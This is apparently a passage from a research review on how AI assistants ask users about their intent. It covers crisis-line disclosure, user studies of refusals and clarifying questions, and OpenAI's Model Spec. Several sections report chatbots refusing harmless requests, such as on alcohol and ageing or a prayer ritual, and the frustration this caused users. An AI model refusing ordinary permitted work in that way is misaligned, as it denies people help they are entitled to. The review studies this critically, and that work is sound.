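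*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* is based on interviews with patients of a US health provider who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason they gave for not disclosing such thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

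### When an honest answer brings a phone call

People can stop disclosing even when the consequence is less serious than hospitalization. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) studied people who had thought about killing themselves in the past six months. Three times a day for 30 days, the participants rated their suicidal thoughts on their phones. If they rated thoughts of killing themselves or wanting to die at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. The researchers had explained this at the start.

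In a survey afterwards, many participants said they had underrated their suicidal thoughts or hidden them altogether. Yet the call they were avoiding may have helped. When participants' suicidal thoughts had been stronger than usual, the thoughts increased less by the next survey if a researcher had completed a call. The effect was modest, and people who answer the phone may differ from people who don't.

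Knorr and Ammerman also describe an earlier study in which participants understated their suicidal intent to stay below the level at which a researcher would call them. They had lost enough trust to stop answering truthfully, but they completed just as many surveys as before. An AI developer who measured trusting behaviour only by counting the users who left after a question would miss this kind of loss.

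People may also answer questions on the same topic differently depending on who asks. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent* (2022), 10.4% of participants disclosed to research assistants, compared with 5.6% to clinicians. Research assistants may have seemed less likely to send anyone to hospital, but a longer conversation or a friendlier manner could also explain the difference.

### A crisis line that can send the police

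The 988 Lifeline is the US national crisis line, a network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online. If a counsellor believes a caller is about to attempt suicide, the centre can send emergency services without the caller's consent. Some people call this an involuntary rescue.

*The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 210 people who had experienced a mental health crisis and interviewed 26. It is a report from Trans Lifeline, which runs a peer-support line for transgender people and helped to fund the research. The report recommends ending interventions without consent and investing more in services that don't use them, which would favour lines like Trans Lifeline's. About half of those surveyed were transgender, and almost three-quarters had a non-physical disability, so their answers can't be generalised to all callers.

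Of the 210 people, 75 said they were unlikely to contact a crisis line in future. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for being unlikely to contact a crisis line | People, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Don't want to deal with emergency responders, including police | 66 (88%) |
| Don't want to go to a psychiatric hospital | 60 (80%) |
| Don't want the line to find their location without permission | 46 (61%) |
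| Don't want to share personal difficulties with a stranger | 26 (35%) |

Most of these people worried less about confiding in a stranger than about what the stranger might do. Among the 86 people who had used a crisis line before, 54 (63%) said they wouldn't feel comfortable revealing how distressed or suicidal they were if the line could track their location, and 24 (28%) said they would.

In the interviews, callers described how they handled the risk questions. One always began by denying any danger, even when actively suicidal, but then had to sound distressed enough to keep the operator on the line. Another compared the questions to a gate and feared that a wrong answer would lead to coercion. A third said they might hang up if an operator asked whether they were safe, because the question seemed meant to reassure the operator. This objection would remain even if the line never sent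 the police.

Another caller wondered whether the operator could find out where they were, but thought that asking would look incriminating. The suspicion was plausible, since Distress Centre's manual allows responders to ask about a caller's surroundings without revealing that they are trying to locate the caller. A service that wants callers to know its rules has to explain them unprompted, because some people won't dare to ask.

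The Lifeline defends its policy in a 2024 statement on police involvement. Under the policy, counsellors should contact emergency services only if the danger is imminent or an attempt is under way, and only if they can't agree with the caller on a less invasive plan. The Lifeline argues that people in a suicidal crisis usually remain ambivalent about dying, and that distress can stop them from considering other ways to reduce their pain. By this reasoning, a caller who refuses help might want it an hour later.

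However, the Lifeline accepts the critics' point about trust. It requires centres to teach counsellors that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame and deter people from seeking help again. The two sides disagree about whether preventing some deaths justifies these harms. To settle this, one would need to know how many people survived because of an intervention and how many died because they were afraid to call, and neither document has that evidence.

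### How a rare event can deter many people

Involuntary rescues are uncommon. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports figures from Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the 988 network, on about two million calls between 2019 and 2023. Emergency services went out after roughly 2% of calls, and about half of those dispatches, or about 1% of calls, were involuntary. The figures come from only some of the centres and mostly from before the 988 number existed, and Vibrant's research director acknowledged they might not be perfect.

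Leigh and colleagues think such figures are too low. They cite a 2022 survey of US states in which an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch and 16.9% led to a visit from a mobile crisis team. A few states with high rates raised these averages, and the medians were 2.0% and 7.0%. The survey also covered lines outside the 988 network and didn't show how many callers had agreed to the visit, so its numbers don't contradict an estimate of 1% for involuntary rescues alone.

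But the 1% figure covers all callers, most of whom aren't in immediate danger and would never have faced a rescue. Among those whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, about a quarter had an involuntary rescue and another quarter agreed to one. Someone deciding whether to reveal a plan to kill themselves that night therefore has much more reason to be afraid than the average caller.

A serious consequence can also outweigh a likely benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that telling the truth makes a call 1 unit better for the caller if no rescue follows, and that an unwanted police visit leaves them 20 units worse off. Telling the truth then benefits them on average only if the chance of a visit is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. At 1%, they would gain an average of 0.79 units, but at 25% they would lose 4.25. This calculation uses the caller's own view of the harms and benefits, and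 leaves out the possibility that the visit saves their life, which is the Lifeline's main reason for sending it.

People also rarely know the true probability. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because they were studying in another state and didn't know its reporting laws. Someone that unsure may assume the worst. The widow could do the same if an assistant asked what she needed from the phone without explaining what it would do with her answer.

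Stories about bad outcomes can make those outcomes seem more common than they are. Many of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed had learned about police visits from their own experience or from friends and relatives. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, the most common theme was that disclosure leads to punishment, which appeared in 31 videos (34.4%). Nine of those videos described going to hospital after an honest disclosure. People have less reason to post a video when nothing happens after they disclose. About one in five US adults worry that using 988 would bring the police or force them to go to hospital, according to a Pew survey cited by CBS News.

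Concealment may seem less harmful than disclosure. A quarter of Blanchard's concealers believed that it had hurt their progress in therapy, but most reported no effect. They could also still tell the therapist later, whereas they couldn't take back a disclosure. The 1% figure doesn't include the harm from concealment either, because nobody can count the people who never called or who called and lied.

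### Explaining the consequences first

Blanchard asked 64 of the concealers how a therapist could make them more comfortable being honest. Half wanted some assurance about reporting. Twenty wanted a promise that the therapist wouldn't report them, eight wanted to know in advance what would trigger a report, and four wanted a say in the decision. Only five mentioned a closer or more trusting relationship. Ten wanted the therapist to ask them directly, including one whose therapist had raised suicide at the first session and never mentioned it again.

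Therapists usually can't promise never to act on what a client discloses, but they can explain when they would. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who work with military clients describe telling them that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to hospital, and that they would discuss it together first if hospital became a possibility. The clinicians believe this helps, but their clients might describe it differently.

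Staff at youth helplines rely more on the relationship. Williams, Kloess and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 staff from three UK services for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*. The staff said they asked openly about suicide to show young people that they could talk about it there, then explored what had led to the thoughts. They preferred using their own judgment to following a script, and some avoided rushing the decision to call emergency services because it could damage the relationship. If they did need to call, they thought it important to tell the young person who they were calling and why.

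Staff believed this openness made young people trust them more and disclose more. Williams and colleagues didn't interview the young people or observe any conversations, so they can't confirm that. The services also had no agreed definition of "imminent" risk, which makes it hard to tell a young person exactly what will trigger a call. Two services recorded personal details that young people mentioned, without asking for explicit consent, in case staff needed them later. A young person who discovered this might think the friendly conversation had been a way to collect information.

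Explaining the rules also shows people what to hide. One of Leigh and colleagues' interviewees wanted crisis lines to be upfront so that callers could lie if they needed to. But people already guess where the threshold is, and if they guess too low, they hide thoughts that would never have led to a rescue. An explanation should help those people most. It may do little for someone with a plan for tonight, because it would confirm their fear.

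An AI assistant could also explain the consequences of an answer before it asks about suicide. It could say that it won't state a lethal dose whatever the answer and, if that is true, that it can't call anyone. If the developer's staff might read the conversation or contact the police, the assistant would have to say so or leave out the reassurance, because a user who was reassured and then visited by the police would be right not to trust it again.

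### What people wanted from a chatbot

*Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 had used language models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had sought support from a chatbot and been refused help with something. The study then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

One user was chatting about alcohol and ageing when the assistant declined to give medical advice. He said he no longer felt it was on his side, and he began to wonder what it would do with the information. He had mentioned only that one drink now made him tired, so even a mild refusal on a harmless subject could make him feel watched. Another user was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses. She hadn't asked it to, and found such replies insulting. A third felt shame when a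 chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something.

Some users later changed their views of a refusal. One, who had felt angry and sad, came to think ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The survey participants rated the effect of refusals in sample scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, both close to the middle of the scale. The scenarios came mostly from online complaints, so the ratings don't show how people feel about refusals in general.

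When the interviewers asked what the chatbots should have done, some users said they wanted to be asked a question. The man who had talked about alcohol suggested, "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" He said this wouldn't make him feel unsafe. The woman who had asked about prayer wanted the chatbot to ask what people meant, and compared this to politely asking someone's pronouns.

The professionals wanted to find out more before deciding how to respond. One discussed a user who had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She could see why the chatbot would disengage, but in her own practice she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The user might, for example, have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent, and a refusal would leave that problem undiscovered.

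Another professional said her concern about suicide rises with each yes to a series of questions. Like Vera House's volunteers, she asks whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out. She also asks whether they have tried that method before, and she may ask them to rate their intent from one to five. She therefore doesn't have to give her strongest response to a single alarming word.

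But people who know the steps can stop disclosing just before the one they fear. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one participant told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts but hid her intent and her plan, because she wanted to talk without ending up in hospital. Her therapist had reason to worry but couldn't tell how much danger she was in. If each yes leads to a stronger intervention, the people in most danger have the most reason to answer falsely.

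One professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* said that after she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, some clients feel she has broken their trust and decide to tell her nothing more so that she won't call the police again. She hopes to repair the relationship over time, and doubts that an AI could do the same. An assistant often has no later session to try in. The woman who had asked about prayer switched to Gemini after several refusals from ChatGPT.

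### Resenting suspicion and wanting to explain

The users who resented the chatbot's suspicion were complaining about refusals, not questions. The chatbot had misread what they meant, and a question would have let them correct it before it refused. Their resentment is therefore consistent with wanting the chatbot to question them.

Wording probably accounts for part of the difference. "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" reflects back what the person seems to mean and asks them to confirm it, whereas "Why do you want to know?" asks them to justify themselves. The man who was tired after one drink only needed the chatbot to understand that he was describing his own experience. But the same wording can still sound accusatory. "It seems like you're saying you want to read your partner's messages. Am I right?" would probably offend the widow more than "What do you need from the phone?"

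Timing may matter too. If an assistant asks before it refuses, people can explain what they meant. If it refuses first, they have to argue against a decision, and may sound as if they are trying to get round a rule. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research on GPs and similar services, cites evidence that the timing and context of questions about suicide affect whether patients disclose. But asking early isn't always enough. Blanchard's client, for example, was waiting for the therapist to raise the subject again.

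Of the reasons people stop disclosing, the consequences of answering have the best evidence. Blanchard's suicidal clients differed from other clients with secrets in their fear of practical consequences, but not in their shame. Knorr and Ammerman's participants adjusted their ratings when a high rating would lead to a phone call. Neither study randomly assigned people to different consequences, but both fit the idea that people want to explain when they think it will help them and hold back when they think it will hurt them. The chatbot users expected that explaining themselves would get them the help they had asked for, while the crisis-line callers expected that telling the truth might bring the police.

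The wish for a clarifying question suggests that the widow might not mind being asked about the phone if she could see that any honest answer would lead to some help. A carer who fears that the bank will freeze an account might still mind being asked, because an assistant can't promise what the bank will do. The wish doesn't show that the answer would reveal who is harmless, since a controlling partner would also welcome a chance to explain.

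The evidence about what chatbot users want is thin. Interviews with six volunteers can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. People with a strong memory of a refusal were probably more likely to take part than people who had shrugged one off. The interviewers also showed participants six design suggestions drawn from the survey, which may have influenced what the participants asked for.

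People also can't always predict how they would react. The man who proposed "Am I right?" knew his remark about alcohol was innocent, and he was imagining a chatbot that would accept his answer. He might have felt differently if it had asked and still refused after he answered.

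## Experiments with users: clarifying questions, refusals and partial answers

In interviews, some chatbot users said they would have preferred a question to a refusal. Experiments can check such preferences, but most so far have tested either questions or refusals without comparing the two.

### Two questions before the answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half of them, chosen at random, answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. The others got the recommendation straight away.

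Each person made three decisions, and two of the three recommendations contained a planted mistake. In one task, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they would rather install it themselves. Some people who said yes then got a recommendation for a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. They could spot the mistake by checking the recommendation against a list of requirements that stayed on the screen.

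| Measure | No questions | Two preference questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

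General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of those who got questions agreed that the questions had made them trust the final answer more. They may have misjudged the questions' effect on them, or they may have trusted that one answer more without changing their view of the assistant. A developer who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the questions did nothing, although people were reading less and accepting more.

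The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the gap barely changed. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the answers now fitted people's tastes better. They asked for a different option out of personal preference after 11% of answers, compared with 19% in the other group.

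The harm from the extra acceptance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment contained a mistake, far more than most users would put up with. If one answer in 10 were wrong and people behaved as they did here, they would accept 135 more correct answers and 13 more faulty ones for every 1,000 answers. The extra correct answers may justify the extra faulty ones for restaurant bookings, but not for doses of medicine.

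### Why a question can make people check less

People missed mistakes more often in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They pointed out the mistake in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first comes from research on how people in conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. Someone who has said they want to fit the lock themselves, and then reads about one they can, may feel that the matter is settled. The second is that an answer that matches a person's wishes looks carefully considered, wherever the match came from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the parts with questions always matched the person's choice, while the other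 parts used an option picked at random. Familiarity with the topic could also explain the faster reading, but it doesn't easily explain why people accepted more mistakes.

The same thing could happen with the phone request. Suppose the widow says she needs the photographs by Friday, and the assistant asks whether she would rather apply online or by phone. If it then recommends an online procedure that takes a month, she may notice that it is online but overlook that it misses her deadline. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of its answer that draw on the user's replies. They also suggest that it tell users which requirements it has checked, or prompt them to compare the answer with what they need.

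This experiment therefore suggests that a preference question can lead people to rely on an assistant too much, which is a different danger from the one that librarians and crisis lines warn about. The experiment gave people no reason to feel accused, because they got a recommendation whichever option they chose. Only 17% agreed that the questions took extra effort. Nobody had to live with the lock or the apartment, so people may check more carefully when they are making a decision for themselves.

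### Questions about people's own health

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested clarifying questions on a subject that mattered more to the participants, health. The Google Research team held three rounds of interviews with 33 people who each had a real health question, then ran an experiment with 130 others.

In the first round, 10 people with unexplained symptoms tried two chatbots. One answered immediately, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the one that asked questions first. One man said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that he felt more confident because it asked for more information before answering.

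In the second round, the chatbot answered at once and put its questions in or after the answer. Only one of the 10 people replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one man thought they were rhetorical. The answers were long, and people skimmed them.

When an assistant gives a cautious answer first and then invites the person to say more, the person may not notice the invitation. An unnoticed invitation won't offend them, but it won't help them either. In the decision model, half of innocent askers accepted the invitation, which raised the score by 0.149. If only a tenth accepted it, the gain would be 0.030. At that rate, the assistant would do better to leave the invitation out if more than about 7% of harmful askers used it to lie. To make the invitation easier to notice, an assistant could keep the cautious answer short and put the invitation on its own line.

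Sayres and colleagues solved the problem by putting the questions in the main conversation and the answer in a panel beside it. In the final experiment, each person discussed their health question with this "Wayfinding AI" and with an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The Wayfinding AI's first reply included a clarifying question in 88% of the conversations that people shared with the researchers, compared with 8% for Gemini. For example, when someone wanted to understand a test result, it asked about recent infections, surgery or injuries.

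When people compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI, the one that asked questions, for helpfulness, relevant questions, fit with their situation and understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose for a future topic.

Conversations with the Wayfinding AI were longer than those with Gemini, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. Among people who wanted to know the cause of a symptom, the averages were 5.0 and 3.3. The extra turns could be a burden on people's time or a sign of interest. The side panel may also explain some of the preference for the Wayfinding AI, since Gemini's answers had the ordinary layout.

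These questions were more personal than questions about earbuds, but people could easily see how their replies would improve the answer. The paper's example of an open-ended question is what someone hopes to achieve with a workout plan. This question asks about purpose, but it is harmless because no honest reply would stop the person from getting the plan. The final experiment also excluded mental health, where a question about symptoms can lead to a question about suicide.

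### Partial answers and refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* compared chatbot replies that withhold something. Its 480 participants each rated eight exchanges. Before each one, they read a motive and imagined that it was theirs. One request was for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The innocent motive was to help a relative recover photos and messages, and the harmful one was to expose someone else's private conversations.

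The chatbot gave one of five replies. It answered in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, redirected the person by declining and offering information on a related, safer topic, or partially complied. "Partial compliance" meant giving a general answer that left out specific, usable details without saying so.

Users rated full answers at about 5.5 out of 7 for both satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. They rated their frustration at 2.3 and feeling disturbed (bothered, hurt or distressed) at 1.9. The table shows how much the other replies changed these scores.

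| Reply | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration | Feeling disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
| Refusal with explanation | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a flat refusal on all four measures. The difference was greatest in how disturbed people felt, the measure closest to taking offence. Explaining a refusal helped somewhat, but people still much preferred a vague answer to a well-explained refusal.

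The participant's motive made almost no difference to most ratings. *Let Them Down Easy!* states that people in harmful roles reacted more negatively to refusals than people in innocent roles, but this relies on reading some regression coefficients in isolation. The regression has overlapping terms for the motive, the reply, and whether the reply suited the motive, and adding up all the terms that apply to each group gives a different result. Satisfaction was 3.94 points lower among innocent askers who got a flat refusal, and 3.28 points lower among harmful askers who got one, than among innocent askers who got a full answer. With partial compliance, the gaps were 1.56 and 1.58 points. A refusal therefore seems to upset innocent askers at least as much as harmful ones, and a partial answer avoids most of that dissatisfaction.

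However, the experiment may overstate how much people like partial compliance, because the chatbot didn't say it was holding back and participants thought it had largely done what they asked. A widow who followed a vague answer for an hour before realising that it avoided her question might trust the assistant less than if it had refused. In the cautious answer to the phone request, the assistant begins by saying what it won't explain. This makes the answer more like redirection, which people liked much less, but it offers more help than the redirections did because it gives each innocent asker a specific route to what they need. It would probably score somewhere between partial compliance and redirection, but the experiment didn't include a reply that was open about what it withheld and gave that much help.

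Many of the requests were also plainly harmless, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Refusing to answer these looks absurd, which may have exaggerated how much people dislike refusals. The motives were imaginary too, so someone pretending to want another person's messages wouldn't be really disappointed not to get them. The researchers also couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles.

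### When refusals accumulate

People usually judge an assistant after many replies, not one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 questions with an AI system's replies. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of its other answers were right and half were wrong. Some groups saw only a refusal, while others also saw a reason, for example that the system had found conflicting information.

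When the system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, giving a reason made no significant difference (1.24 and 1.41). Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when refusals are rare. Repeated wording could also explain the result. The system had only two reasons to give, so people saw each one once if they got two refusals and twice if they got four. A reason may have read like a template the second time.

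An assistant that gives the same explanation every time it asks about a user's purpose could have this problem. "I ask everyone who asks about this" may reassure someone the first time, but it may sound automatic to a carer who reads it whenever he asks about his wife's accounts.

People preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the right ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which reply serves people best. For example, a vague or even false answer about the phone might please the widow more than an honest refusal.

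Refusals did not change the system's overall rating, which combined 13 items, including how trustworthy, likable and useful it seemed. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated a system that never refused 0.41 points higher out of 5. The stable overall rating suggests that a few unsatisfying responses needn't ruin someone's opinion of an assistant. But these refusals only admitted a lack of knowledge. Refusing the phone request implies something about the person who asked, and people might forgive that less easily. The participants were also paid to read all 18 answers, so they had no reason to leave after the first refusal.

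### Polite wording and the sense of being controlled

Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom to choose. People may get angry, and may hold on to their original plan more firmly to show that the decision is theirs. Asking people about their purpose could provoke reactance if the question implies that they need the assistant's permission.

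Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied reactance with 158 people. In one scenario, participants imagined they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now planned to have fast food for dinner. They told a chatbot their plan, and it replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what not to eat and what to eat instead. The polite one might say that it respected their choice and ask whether they had considered something lighter. The third let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

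| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Slip and correction | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot made people less angry, felt less controlling and was more persuasive than the direct one, although some people found it boring. So wording can make an unwelcome message easier to accept. In the police interviews, adding "I'm just trying to understand" didn't stop "why" from sounding like blame. The polite chatbot did more than add a courteous preface, which may explain the different result. It presented the choice as the person's own, while the direct chatbot gave orders. An assistant could likewise leave people free not to answer, but only if its help doesn't depend on what they say.

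The slip is the style most relevant to questions about intent. Its second half was as mild as the polite message, but people felt about as angry and threatened as they did with the direct chatbot. The softer wording didn't undo the disapproval they had already seen. An assistant that wrote "Is this your own phone, or are you trying to get into someone else's? No judgement!" might fail in the same way.

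In Cox and colleagues' study, the chatbot asked every participant what they were planning to do before it gave feedback, so the study didn't test whether a question about intent causes reactance. The participants were also reacting to advice about an imagined dinner.

The reason an AI system gives for a request also matters, and its effect can vary from person to person. Penn State's *How AIs ask for personal information is important for gaining user trust* (2021) describes an experiment in which 330 people saw a mock website that asked for personal information. The AI said it needed the information to improve, said it would use it to find news articles for the person, gave both reasons, or gave none. Experienced users trusted the AI more when it asked for their help improving. Giving both reasons reduced privacy concerns among less experienced users but could increase them among experienced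 ones. Explaining a question, as librarians advise, may therefore work less consistently for an AI system than it seems to at a reference desk, where the librarian can see the patron's face and try a different explanation.

### Whether people tell a machine more

Asking users about their purpose might damage trust less if people found it easier to confide in a machine than in a person. The best-known evidence for this is a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues. People talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, as if at a clinic. The researchers told some that a person was controlling it and others that it was fully automatic. The experiment had 239 participants, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. Those who thought the interviewer was automatic were less afraid to disclose personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression,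 according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*.

Both groups met the same interviewer, so the difference came from what they believed about it. Lucas's explanation, in a USC Today announcement, was that people admit more when they are anonymous. A machine offers this advantage only if people believe that nobody else will see what they say. Users who have read that companies store chats, or that staff can review them, may not believe this.

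Later studies found less of an advantage for machines. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, found no difference between a chatbot and a human in how intimate people said their disclosures were. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), 114 people across three laboratory experiments answered questions from a person, a small robot and a smart speaker. They talked about similar themes in similar ways with all three. Dolan (2025) reports the opposite of Lucas's result in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. People shared more with a chatbot when they thought it was human, but the study had only 22 participants.

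Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, returned to the clinical setting but did not directly replicate the 2014 experiment. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that led up to the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing in a chat window, or a chatbot. Average scores for willingness to disclose were 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor in the chat window and 3.85 for the chatbot.

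People were clearly less willing to tell the chatbot than the doctor in the room. The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor, which is the comparison closest to Lucas's, was not statistically significant. It was also a weak test, because many participants apparently thought the typing doctor was a program. When Alsaad and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, those with the typing doctor averaged 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

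The two experiments also measured different things: participants in Lucas's 2014 experiment answered real questions about themselves, while those in the 2026 study said what they would do in a consultation they had only read about. People may expect to be more guarded with a chatbot than they turn out to be. But while shame may be weaker in front of a machine, fear of losing help doesn't depend on whether the listener is human. Lucas's participants had little reason to think that the interviewer would do anything with their answers, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant for help with a phone knows that it may refuse.

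### An experiment on purpose questions

None of these experiments compared asking users why they want something with asking about their preferences, answering cautiously or refusing. Zheng and colleagues tested only questions about preferences, *Let Them Down Easy!* included no replies that asked a question, and Nahar and colleagues list requests for clarification as a topic for future study. The decision model therefore still relies on a guess for its most important number, the share of innocent people who leave when an assistant asks why they want something.

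A researcher could estimate it by recruiting people who currently need something from the phone or account of a partner who has died or is ill. In a survey some weeks earlier, the participants would describe their situation. They would then take the problem to an assistant, which would open with one of six replies chosen at random:

| Reply | Wording or content |
|---|---|
| Preference question | "Would you like every step, or just the name of the office to contact?" |
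| Purpose question | "What do you need from the phone?" |
| Purpose question with a reason | "The procedure differs for death and illness. What do you need from the phone?" |
| Cautious answer | The lawful routes for each situation |
| Cautious answer with an invitation | The same, then "If you'd like to tell me more, I can be more specific." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with getting into another person's phone." |

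Anyone who replied to a question would get the same lawful routes as in the cautious answer, with the most relevant one first. Any difference between the groups would then come mainly from the question, not the quality of the help. Everyone, including those who left or got a refusal, would receive the full set of routes at the end.

Participants would have to get the same payment no matter when they closed the window, or they would stay for the money. Someone who leaves after a question has received nothing, while someone who leaves after a cautious answer may have everything they need, so the researcher would have to ask a week or two later whether people had solved the problem. The researcher would also have to give them a chance to use the assistant again for something else. The earlier survey would show whether those who stayed had told the assistant the truth, and a trust scale at the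 end would show whether reported trust is related to any of this behaviour.

The experiment could also test whether people object to the question or to what might follow from it. Half of the people in that group would read "I can help whatever your answer is" before the purpose question. If far fewer of them left than in the other half, fear of losing help would be a large part of the problem. If just as many left, the question itself would be the more likely cause.

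The experiment would need about 690 people for each reply, or more than 4,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who leave from 10% to 15%. With 90 people per group, as Zheng and colleagues had, it could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 26%. Recruiting thousands of bereaved people and carers would be hard, so a first study might compare only the purpose question and the cautious answer.

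Estimating how many people with harmful intent would lie about it requires a different method, because people such as stalkers won't volunteer for a study. Researchers could run a game in which a chatbot releases a code, worth a small bonus, only to players with a certain reason for wanting it. Some players would have that reason, and the others would have to lie to get the code. The code would be harmless, but people may lie more freely in a game than in real life, or put less effort into lying because little is at stake.

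A company that runs an assistant could learn more from its own users by randomly varying its replies to real ambiguous requests and counting how many users stay and how many return. The experiment would have many participants and real stakes, but the company would rarely know which users had innocent intentions. Researchers could test whether the same question offends more when a person asks it than when an AI does by borrowing the design of *Can AI interview?* (2026), which randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer. Both interviewers followed identical instructions in the same chat window, and participants knew which one they had.

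Researchers shouldn't include people who are currently being abused in any version that withholds help or leaves a record on a shared phone. They could instead show survivors the six replies afterwards, with an advocate present, and ask when they would have closed the window.

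## What models are told to do and what they do in tests

Companies that run AI assistants can't wait for an experiment on asking users about their purpose, because their models already receive requests like the one about the partner's phone. The companies have to give the models some rule for answering.

### Assuming good intent

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". If a request has both an acceptable and an unacceptable reading, the model should assume the acceptable one and not judge the person. For example, if a user types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares, rather than refuse because insider trading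 is a crime.

When a model can't tell what someone wants, OpenAI prefers that it give an answer that works for several interpretations of the request, or make a safe guess. The model should also state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. This is close to giving a cautious answer and then inviting the person to say more. When an assistant acts for someone, for instance by deleting their emails, it should instead check first before doing anything that could have serious consequences or be hard to undo.

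Imagining 1,000 people sending the same message, as Anthropic's constitution suggests, usually favors answering, because most of them are harmless. It can favor refusing when a single harmful sender could do enough damage to outweigh the benefit to everyone else. OpenAI covers many such cases with fixed limits. For example, its models must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, so asking why someone wants one would not change the answer.

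These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the model's honesty about its own abilities. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on intent, but OpenAI announced another revision in October 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

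### What OpenAI lets a stated reason change

In several of OpenAI's examples, the user gives a reason that the model can't check. In one, a user who says they run a shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model lists some common ones without explaining how to carry them out, although a thief could send the same message. OpenAI would regard a thief's doing so as human misuse, for which it may act against the user's account.

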